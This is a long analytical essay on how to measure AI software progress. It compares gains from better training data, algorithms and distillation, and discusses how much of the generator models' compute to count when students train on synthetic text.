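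How the datasets compare also depends on the test. In the grid, models trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, although the Pile is larger and more varied. Its 22 sources include medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Very different data would help on a programming test. The Pile's poor results also make Byrnes's explanation of the Gopher puzzle more plausible, since Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were both trained on it.

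Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment didn't test synthetic data, demonstrations by human experts or text from new sources. The twelvefold gain therefore mostly reflects how much better people have become at extracting and choosing text from the web. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, considers moving from OpenWebText to FineWeb, another filtered web corpus, an algorithmic improvement. Researchers can make such improvements by running experiments on GPUs, without any data from human experts. The web may also contain better text in 2026 than it did in 2018, but Greenblatt expects that effect to be much smaller.

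### Faster training on the same data

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes close to isolating the training method. Contestants compete to train a language model on FineWeb to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 chips. They start from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. In that time the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

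Not all of the contest's 31-fold gain in under two years came from new ideas. The contest started from a design that was already five years old, and contestants at first mostly caught up with published research. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. Muon, an optimizer invented in the contest, was later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

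Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), treats the records as a proxy for progress from 2019 to 2026, which gives a gain of about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size. METR cites a separate analysis by Whitfill with a similar annual rate. The contest measures time, which is a good guide to compute here. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that almost all the speed-up came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

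A rate of 1.6-fold a year compounds to about 17-fold over six years, far above the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for recipes. The contest rate probably overstates the progress that would carry over to other models, because contestants can tune every detail to one model size, one corpus and one target. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. Gundlach found only slightly smaller gains from the speedrun methods at 1.5 billion parameters, however, so they hold up reasonably well over a modest range of sizes. Patel and Han used published recipes with only light tuning, so their figure may understate what the recipes can do.

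The contest can't measure the effect of better data, so Gundlach looked at attempts to reproduce GPT-2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational content. The original was probably trained on about 100 billion tokens. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took fewer than 10 billion tokens, which suggests a tenfold gain. Including this gain raises the total improvement from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

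Gundlach doubts that most of the tenfold gain comes from better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a small corpus, probably repeating it ten times or more, and a larger corpus of the same quality would have reduced the waste from repetition. The amount of training was also poorly matched to the size of the model. Gundlach guesses that better quality would account for only a factor of 2 to 4 if the amount of data were the same.

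That is well below 12, and repetition can't explain the difference if the runs in the grid were too small to repeat any data. Part of the difference may be due to UltraFineWeb being newer than FineWeb-Edu, and the tests also differ. As Gundlach points out, FineWeb-Edu may be unusually well suited to HellaSwag, in which case even the lower figure overstates the benefit of better text. For now, the factor for text quality at small scale and on easy tests could be anywhere from about 2 to 12.

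### Different corpora with the same recipe

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up the opposite contest, in which the training recipe is fixed and participants compete to find the best text. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and five compute scales. The smallest scale takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice Patel and Han's largest budget, and the largest takes about 600 times as much as the smallest.

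Models with 7 billion parameters performed similarly when trained on four well-known public corpora, scoring from 34.2 to 36.9 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers. A good filter made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise pages that resemble answers to instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language, and kept the top 10% of pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens from these pages scored 44.1 on CORE, while one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. The first model also did slightly better on MMLU. Choosing the better of these two carefully filtered corpora therefore reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of 2.

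Finding a good filter took a lot of experimentation. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments and found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good training text. Adding reputable sources, such as Wikipedia and books, improved the weaker corpora but slightly harmed the best one. These findings fit Greenblatt's view that this kind of progress comes from research, since people could not have picked out the best text by reading it.

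The results also give some support for drawing conclusions from small models. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion parameters, and scores at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with them. The scores of different corpora also correlated highly across model designs, even when Li and colleagues replaced the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture. So a corpus that is better at small scale is usually better at larger scale, although the size of its advantage may change.

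One small experiment crossed the filter with better training settings, mainly a higher learning rate. These are the MMLU scores, in percent, for 7-billion-parameter models:

| Text | Original settings | Better settings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| With the filter | 29.2 | 38.3 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the filter and the better settings help independently and that their gains add up. That is roughly true on CORE, where the filter added 2.7 points with the original settings and 4.4 with the better ones. It describes the MMLU results poorly. There, the filter alone added 3.8 points and the better settings alone added 0.1, but together they added 12.9, so most of the joint gain came from their interaction.

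The likely reason is that MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Without the filter, the models scored barely above that level, and a modest improvement in the model had almost no effect on the score. With the filter, the models were good enough for the same change of settings to matter. A useful training method can therefore look worthless when the test is too hard for the models. Patel and Han reduced this risk by using easy benchmarks, but they learned little about harder tasks.

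Estimates of the total gain from data work vary with what they include. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* (2026), Idahl cites reported efficiency gains of 6- to 9-fold to argue that open projects should put most of their compute into data. These gains cover synthetic data as well as filtering and curation.

### Splitting a 600-fold fall in cost

Karpathy's nanochat project gives a rough measure of combined progress in hardware, software, algorithms and data. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, nanochat could match GPT-2's CORE score for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits all four factors but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

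Byrnes suggested a split that multiplies to 600:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 2.5-fold from optimizations for particular hardware and training setups
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 8-fold from better data

The first two items don't count as software progress when it is measured in FLOP. The other two, 8-fold from data and 5-fold from algorithms, multiply to a 40-fold gain, or about 1.7-fold a year over seven years. That is close to the joint rate from the grid. Data again contributes more than algorithms, though the gap is much smaller than the one between 12.0 and 3.7.

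The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the hardware figure comes from an outside estimate, by Epoch AI. Byrnes chose plausible values for the other factors to see whether an account of algorithmic progress could fit the total, and says the check was quick. The hardware figure is also open to dispute. Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which would leave 60-fold for everything else instead of 100-fold. Training nanochat on OpenWebText would be a fairly easy way to test the factor for data.

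### Differences between developers

All these experiments use open recipes and mostly open corpora. The leading companies rarely reveal their training data, so evidence about it has to come from comparing finished models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and colleagues ran a regression on 809 models and converted the effects of release period and developer, and the remainder specific to each model, into equivalent amounts of compute.

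The progress that all developers shared amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Converting this to a yearly rate would be misleading because the estimates don't show steady growth, with shared progress already slightly higher in the middle period than in the last.

Differences between developers were much larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

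A large developer effect is good evidence that a company does something valuable across its models that others don't, but it can't show that the valuable thing is data. Mertens and colleagues define the effect broadly, to include fine-tuning methods, high-quality datasets, teacher models and excellent engineering, and their regression has no variable for any of them. Microsoft's result is suggestive because its small Phi models trained on textbooks written by GPT models. But a team with good data may also have good engineers, and the regression can't separate their effects.

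Data progress also affects the other parts of the regression. When most developers adopt a better published corpus, the benefit counts as shared progress. If a company gives one model extra mathematics text, the benefit counts toward that model's remainder. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics specifically. The developer effect is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what data contributed.

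Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from larger models. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6ND, where N is the model's own parameter count and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. If a small model learns from text that a much larger one wrote, this figure leaves out the compute used to train and run the larger model, which makes the small model's developer look more efficient.

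## What models gain from text written by other models

A student model can benefit from a generator's text for three reasons. The text may contain knowledge that the student's other data lacks. It may present familiar information in a form that is easier to learn from, for example by turning a rambling web page into questions and answers. Or the benefit may come from a filter that keeps only the generator's best output.

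Extra knowledge is the only gain that clearly requires a better generator. A fairly weak model can tidy up a page, and a program that runs code can filter solutions from any source. If the gain comes from knowledge, student models should keep getting better as generators improve, but if it comes from format, the gain should level off once the generator is competent at rewriting.

### The main kinds of synthetic data

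A generator rephrases web text by taking a page and an instruction, such as "rewrite this as a tutorial", and writing a new version with the same content. The student model then trains on the facts without the clutter, or on several wordings of the same facts. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues found that this made pretraining about three times as fast. NVIDIA has since rephrased around 2 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The main danger is that the generator adds claims that are not in the source. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), Yu and Xiong used a 1-billion-parameter model to turn documents into questions and answers. Without special training, the model gave wrong or unsupported answers 57% of the time.

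For lessons and exercises, the generator starts from a topic or a few keywords and writes something new, such as a textbook chapter. No source document supplies the content, so the facts have to come from the generator. The team behind phi-1, a small Microsoft coding model from 2023, argued that models perform better when trained on text as clear as a textbook. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) credits the phi series with pioneering this approach. The developers of a later version, Phi-4, thought the approach particularly good for reasoning, but acknowledged that it leaves a model less grounded in facts and more likely to make things up.

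A reasoning trace is a worked solution to a problem. The generator writes it, and the student trains on the steps as well as the answer. Hugging Face post-trained its SmolLM3 model almost entirely on output from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and GLM-4.5's developers generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for midtraining. A better generator is more useful here because it can solve harder problems. But a trace can reach the right answer through a faulty step, which the student then learns.

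A student can also imitate a teacher's output probabilities. Both models read the same text, and training pushes the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. After "she poured the tea into a", the text contains one word, perhaps "cup". The teacher also gives some probability to "mug" and almost none to "bicycle", so the student learns more from each position than it would from the text alone. This helps most when examples are scarce, according to *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026). With plenty of human-labelled examples, the student can learn much of the same information from the examples themselves.

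Finally, a model can train on its own answers after a check removes the wrong ones. If it solves a problem one time in five, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 89% of the time. Training on the correct solutions makes success more likely on the first attempt. The new information comes from the check, so this method doesn't need a stronger model to generate the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on the same principle. The method can't help with problems the model never solves, and it works badly where checks are unreliable. Filtering can also add a lot of value to a stronger model's output, as it did in the coding-puzzle experiment that Davidson and colleagues described.

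### Rewritten text works best in a mixture

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their ordinary text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers, and also wrote new textbook chapters. They judged the trained models by their loss on 15 collections of English text.

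Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast at larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Textbook chapters were less useful. Training on them alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens.

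Rewriting may make pages easier to learn from but narrow the range of language. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that students mainly absorb the generator's knowledge, because in that case a larger share of its text should have helped more. The gain can't come from training on exam-style questions, because the test was loss on ordinary text.

Even so, the 5- to 10-fold figure partly reflects a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues liken their clean-up prompt to aggressive filtering, and a lab that already filters its pages has less to gain from rewriting them. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* likewise reports smaller gains when the source text is better. Multiplying this figure by the gains from filtering that Li and colleagues found would therefore be a mistake. The figure also leaves out the generator's compute.

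Some researchers have worried about model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. Kang and colleagues tested a single round of such training and saw no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but the higher losses from textbook chapters resembled what the theory predicts.

### Larger generators rarely write better pretraining text

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of generators in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They usually trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student on 21 billion tokens, half filtered web text and half rewritten pages, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The best corpus of ordinary web text, from the DataComp-LM project, scored 13.8. Whether rewriting beat that depended on the format. Pages rewritten as mathematics problems scored 15.3, as tables 14.8, as lists of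 common questions 14.5 and as tutorials 14.3, while summaries and Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored below the ordinary web text.

They then varied the size of the generator, using five models from Google's Gemma 3 family and the mathematics format:

| Generator size | 0.5B student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 11.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1B | 12.1 | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
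| 4B | 11.5 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| 12B | 11.5 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| 27B | 11.5 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 16.7 |

Increasing the generator's size from 270 million to 1 billion parameters helped every student, but larger generators brought no consistent further benefit. The 12-billion-parameter generator did best with the largest student, but its lead of about 0.2 over the 1-billion-parameter generator could easily be noise, since scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 between random seeds.

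Kang and colleagues found a similar plateau at a larger size when they used Llama 3 models to rewrite pages for a 1-billion-parameter student. The 8-billion-parameter generator produced better text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one brought no further improvement, and its clean-up rewrites were consistently worse. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, found that quality rose as the generator grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters and started to level off at 8 billion.

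The plateau probably depends on the difficulty of the instructions. Niklaus and colleagues got 13.7 from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.6 from a 4-billion one when they used a long prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting. Hugging Face's online account of the same project reports slightly better results from newer versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, so generator quality does matter, though size doesn't predict it well.

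Skill at rewriting seems to matter more than general ability. Models trained on text rewritten by SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored an average of 16.6 across the four best formats, compared with 14.5 for text from a Qwen 3 model of the same size. SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically on rewriting tasks. Its output was also more varied. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, 115 of Qwen 3's texts began with identical words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Models learned more from SmolLM2's texts even though only 68% of those texts contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's.

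The students in these experiments trained on only 21 billion tokens, which is about 3.4 per parameter for the largest one, far below the common ratio of 20. A student at that stage may still have too much basic material to learn to benefit from the extra knowledge of a 27-billion-parameter generator. Even a small generator has usually been trained on far more text than these students, so its knowledge may have helped them, although the plateau is good evidence that a larger generator's additional knowledge didn't.

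The benefit of a format also depends on the test. With SmolLM2, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points over ordinary web text. On HellaSwag and another common-sense test, rewritten text did worse than ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing data that resembles the benchmark with data that is better in general. Some of the gain from question-and-answer formats probably comes from familiarity with the format, which can be useful in a chatbot but shouldn't count as general ability.

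### Separating format from knowledge

Researchers can isolate the effect of format by preventing the generator from adding its own content. *RePro* (2025) compares a small model trained to rewrite pages faithfully with a much stronger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that writes questions and answers without this constraint. The stronger model's text helped students more with reading comprehension and world knowledge, but students trained on the faithful rewrites did better overall. *RePro* attributes much of the gain from the stronger model's text to knowledge that model passed on. If that's right, a generator's knowledge can raise scores on factual questions while helping less with other tasks.

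Yu and Xiong tested faithfulness more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter generator to produce text that was well written, faithful to its source, and useful to the student at its current stage. The share of faithful questions and answers rose from 35% to 96%.

Yu and Xiong gave their student models only a tenth of the fresh text that is normally optimal for their size. They then measured how much of the gap between students that repeated this text and students with plenty of fresh text each method closed. For a 400-million-parameter student, the full method closed 79% of the gap. Without the reward for faithfulness, it closed 39%, so letting the generator add its own material made the text less useful. Using the same prompts without any reinforcement learning also closed 39%.

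This is fairly strong evidence that format can produce a large gain without new knowledge. A stronger model still helped select the training text, though it wrote none of it. Part of the faithfulness reward came from a small judge model trained on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model.

### Rewriting instead of repeating

A lab that runs out of good text can train on the same pages again or have a model rewrite them. The Chinese developer Moonshot used rewritten text in training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that the team rephrased factual text up to twice, using prompts for different styles and perspectives. For long documents, the generator rewrote one piece at a time, using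 its previous rewrite as a reference. The team also checked that each rewritten piece kept the meaning of its source.

The team tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to a tutorial by DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, one pass over rephrased text gave better results than ten passes over the original. The check on meaning makes it unlikely that the gain came mainly from the generator's own knowledge. Varied wording probably helped the models learn the facts themselves instead of partly memorizing repeated sentences.

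Yu and Xiong measured this advantage by converting each student's score into effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would produce the same score in a single pass. Rewritten text gave 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition for the student with 400 million parameters, 3.7 times as many for the one with 1.1 billion, and 3.4 times as many for the one with 2 billion.

These multipliers are not compute-equivalent gains. The 2-billion-parameter student trained on 69.9 billion tokens to reach 73.9 billion effective tokens, so each token was worth about as much as a fresh one. The smallest student needed 48 billion tokens to get the value of 34 billion fresh ones. Rewriting therefore let these students use more compute productively when fresh text was scarce, but it saved little or no compute compared with having enough fresh text. Whether it counts as an efficiency gain depends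 on whether the lab would otherwise have enough fresh text.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much less optimistic about large models. They extended the usual scaling law with a term for derived text, meaning repeated or paraphrased tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ the number of derived tokens, and η the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one. If η is 1, a paraphrase is as good as new text, and if η is 0, it is worthless. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that η falls as D′ grows. The total benefit approaches a ceiling:

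R* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ

R* is the most that unlimited derived text can be worth, as a multiple of the fresh corpus. The exponents ρ and σ are negative, so the ceiling falls for larger models and for models with more fresh text per parameter. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply these ceilings:

| Model size | Repetition | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11× | 18× |
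| 600 million | 4× | 0.7× |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5× | 0.03× |

By this estimate, paraphrasing would be almost useless for any large model with a normal amount of data. The results from Kimi K2 and from Yu and Xiong seem to conflict with that, but the experiments differ in several ways. Yu and Xiong's students had only about 2 fresh tokens per parameter, where the ceiling is much higher. Their generator was also trained to target what the student had yet to learn, while Qin and colleagues used an ordinary model with fixed prompts. And Qin and colleagues fitted their law to loss on general text, which may hardly change when a model gets better at recalling particular facts. The estimate for 7 billion parameters is also an extrapolation to more than ten times the size of the largest model they trained. Their results are a good reason to doubt that paraphrasing speeds up large models'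 learning in general, but not to doubt that it helps them remember facts.

### One jump or a continuing gain

The evidence so far mostly concerns pretraining text. Labs also use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their best models, and this may explain much of the fall in the cost of running models.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured that fall using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token, so that a model which reasons at length pays for the extra text. They then fitted:

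log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where changes are harder to achieve. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Among the models that offered the best value, prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year on difficult science, mathematics and programming tests.

Some of this came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since their sellers have little room for a markup. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a figure of 3.22 for the science test, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Gundlach and colleagues call this decline algorithmic progress, but in a footnote they include better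 training data and distillation in the term. Their estimate is also for the cost of running a model, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train one.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation explains most of the threefold fall. As the best models improve, the small models that learn from them also improve and reach scores that used to require a larger model.

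A commenter objected that distillation should give only a single jump unless the method itself improves. When a lab first invents it, small models suddenly get much better. After that, small models improve from one version to the next by about as much as large ones do. The gap between Google's small Gemini Flash and large Gemini Pro models, for example, presumably stays about the same across versions.

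Byrnes replied that a 50-billion-parameter student model should turn out better if it learns from a newer, stronger version of Claude than from an older one. A lab using the old teacher might therefore need a 100-billion-parameter student to reach a score that another lab could reach with 40 billion parameters and the new teacher. The commenter accepted that this would keep costs falling.

Both could be right, because the commenter was describing the gap between models released together, while Byrnes was describing the cost of a fixed score over time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that doubling a student's size adds 5 points to its score, and that each year's better teacher adds 8 points at any given size. Next year's student can then get the same score at about a third of the size (a factor of 2^(8/5)), and running it costs roughly a third as much. If the large models also gain 8 points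 a year, the gap between large and small stays constant.

The argument therefore depends on whether better teacher models produce better students. If the teacher only supplied a more convenient format, the 8 points would be a one-time gain. The plateau for rewritten web text is a reason to doubt that better teachers help, although small commercial models probably learn more from worked answers and output probabilities than from such text.

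*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that stronger teachers don't always help when a student model is pretrained on their output probabilities. With a lot of training text, teachers the same size as the student worked better than larger ones. Some large teachers also worked better if they had been trained on fewer tokens.

*ForkLeft* (2026) found the opposite using diffusion language models as students, which can fill in several words at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. An 8-billion-parameter student improved by an average of 1.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and by 3.2 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The larger teacher produced better results on all ten benchmarks, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at the strongest teacher. This is the most direct support for Byrnes's reply, but it comes from only a few teachers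 and an unusual design.

A weaker model can also do some parts of the process better than a strong one if it is trained for them. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), one model writes coding questions, and a student learns from a teacher by practising on them. Training the weaker student model to write questions suited to that particular student and teacher worked better than having the teacher write them. With the tailored questions, the student scored about 35% on one coding benchmark, slightly above its teacher's 33.7%, but it stayed below the teacher on two others. Even the commenter would count better question-writing as a further gain, because it improves the distillation method.

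Byrnes's logic is sound, but nobody has measured how much of the threefold fall comes from distillation. Mixture-of-experts designs also make models cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that these designs offered the best value among downloadable models at moderate and high cost. They also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science test, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They suggested that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs might explain the difference. A fair test would train student models of the same size and design on the output of successive teacher models, and compare them with students trained without a teacher.

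## Counting the compute of the model that wrote the data

Most estimates of software progress leave out the compute behind a model's training text. This makes no difference when people wrote the text, but when a larger model wrote it, the missing compute can be many times the student model's own. The estimates then count the saving as better software, as Ho acknowledges in a note to the Epoch AI essay. This affects Scher's benchmark trend most directly, because the trend includes distilled models.

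The share of compute that estimates omit has probably grown, since Ho describes a shift from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text. If so, measured progress is faster than the fall in the total compute behind each model. A constant share would not distort the trend. If estimates missed half of the true compute in both 2023 and 2025, for example, the ratio between the two years would still be right.

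### The full sum

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list three compute costs that come with synthetic data: training the generator, running it to write the data, and training the student. Human-written text involves only the last. The sum is:

C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_G·D_W + s·C_G

The first term is the compute used to train the student, which has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens. The second is the compute used to write the data, where the generator has N_G parameters and writes D_W tokens. The factor in the second term is 2 because writing takes only a forward pass. C_G is the compute that trained the generator, and s is the share of it counted toward the student, between 0 and 1.

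In a hypothetical case, a student model takes 10²³ FLOP to train and matches an ordinary model that took 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's generator has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Generating 100 billion tokens for the student took another 2 × 10²² FLOP.

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.0 × 10²³ | 10 |
| Training and writing | 1.2 × 10²³ | 8.3 |
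| Training, writing and a twentieth of the generator | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
| Training, writing and the whole generator | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 |

A gain of 0.1 means that the whole process used ten times as much compute as ordinary training. Counting about 9% of the generator's training compute toward the student raises the gain to 1, where distillation neither saves nor wastes compute. A lab that built the generator only to train students would need to train at least 12 like this one to save compute.

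Writing the data takes little compute in this example, but the amount depends on how much text the lab discards. D_W has to include every token the generator writes, including those the filter removes. If the 100 billion tokens were the best tenth of a larger batch, writing would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the gain would fall from 8.3 to 3.3. Outsiders can't tell from the finished dataset how much text was discarded because, as Erben and colleagues point out, the same example might be the best of 10 attempts or the best of 100.

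Producing good data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and training on the result about 10¹¹. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. The gap is usually smaller for language models, although generating Olmo 3's post-training data also took more GPU hours than training the larger model.

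### Sharing out the cost of the generator

The share s makes the biggest difference to the result, and no measurement can supply it.

The argument for counting the generator's training compute as zero is that its developer spent that compute whether or not anyone uses the model to write training data. A lab planning a new student model therefore needs to budget only for writing the data and training the student. Erben and colleagues add that developers can store and share synthetic text like any other dataset, and train quite different models on it.

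This argument works only if someone would have built the generator anyway. Suppose a lab trains a very large model, finds it too expensive to sell, and uses it mainly to teach smaller ones. The compute used to train it is then part of the compute needed to produce the students. But adding all of it to each student's total counts it more than once. With two students, a generator that took 10²⁵ FLOP would be counted as 2 × 10²⁵. It makes more sense to compare the total compute for the generator and all its students with the total for the same number of ordinary models.

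A compromise is to count a share of the generator's training compute equal to the share of its tokens that went to the student. If the generator wrote 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime and 100 billion went to the student, the right share would be a twentieth. A popular commercial model may write far more, which would bring the share close to zero and the gain close to 8.3. However, nobody knows the final share until the generator is retired, and tokens differ in value. A few thousand difficult proofs might teach a student more than millions of customer service replies.

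Erben and colleagues considered counting the training compute of generators, the models that write the data, but concluded that nobody can reliably translate that compute into data quality. Some datasets also come from too many models to count the compute of each. UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with ratings, was built with 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute.

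The most defensible share of the generator's training compute to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. Counting none of it is reasonable when estimating the compute needed to reach an ability that some available model already has. An estimate of the compute a lab needs to reach a new level should include all of it, but only once. Both estimates should include the compute used to generate the data.

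The choice matters much less when a weak generator is good enough. Niklaus and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages about as usefully as much larger ones. Suppose a generator of that size was trained on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and its text was just as useful for training the hypothetical student. The gain would be 8.9 even with all the generator's compute counted. Generator compute is therefore a much bigger problem for estimates that involve worked solutions or output probabilities from a strong model than for estimates that involve rewritten web text.

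An early example of learning from a strong teacher is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, which was trained in 2019 partly on BERT's output probabilities. According to figures that Ho quotes, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute that trained BERT. Ho treats this as a 30- to 40-fold reduction in training compute.

Counting the compute used to train BERT would turn the saving into a small loss, because the total would be 103% of BERT's compute for a model with 97% of its ability. Leaving out that compute is fair here because Google had built BERT for other purposes. But the saving is still somewhat overstated, since an ordinary model slightly worse than BERT would also have taken less compute to train than BERT did.

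### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) tested how much a student model gains from a teacher model, and whether the gain remains when all the compute is counted, including the teacher's. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's output probabilities, not from the actual next word, so any benefit had to come through the teacher.

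In one set of runs, six teachers, ranging from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each taught students of many sizes at fixed compute budgets. In a second set, the students stayed the same while the teachers' size and amount of training varied. A third set paired ten teachers with five sizes of student and varied how long the students trained.

Of everything about the teacher, only its loss turned out to matter. A small teacher with long training and a larger one with shorter training produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss. Busbridge and colleagues fitted this formula:

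L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The last bracket resembles an ordinary scaling law and shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer. The two factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate, and they increase as the teacher gets better. The remaining letters are fitted constants, and d₁ sets the point where the teacher starts to outclass the student.

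A better teacher gives the student a lower loss to aim for, but the student falls further short of it. Eventually the shortfall grows by more than the target drops, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. This is known as the capacity gap, and it may be why *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* found that larger teachers sometimes did worse.

The formula matches the measured losses to within about 1%. It can't be exactly right, because it never predicts a student loss below the teacher's, and in some runs the student finished with a lower loss than its teacher.

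Busbridge and colleagues then compared distillation with ordinary training under four ways of counting compute, which included or left out the teacher's forward passes and, separately, the teacher's training. The forward passes can take a lot of compute because the teacher has to process every token the student trains on. Per token, the teacher uses roughly 2 operations per parameter and the student uses roughly 6, so a teacher with three times the student's parameters doubles the compute needed to train the student. A teacher with ten times the parameters more than quadruples it.

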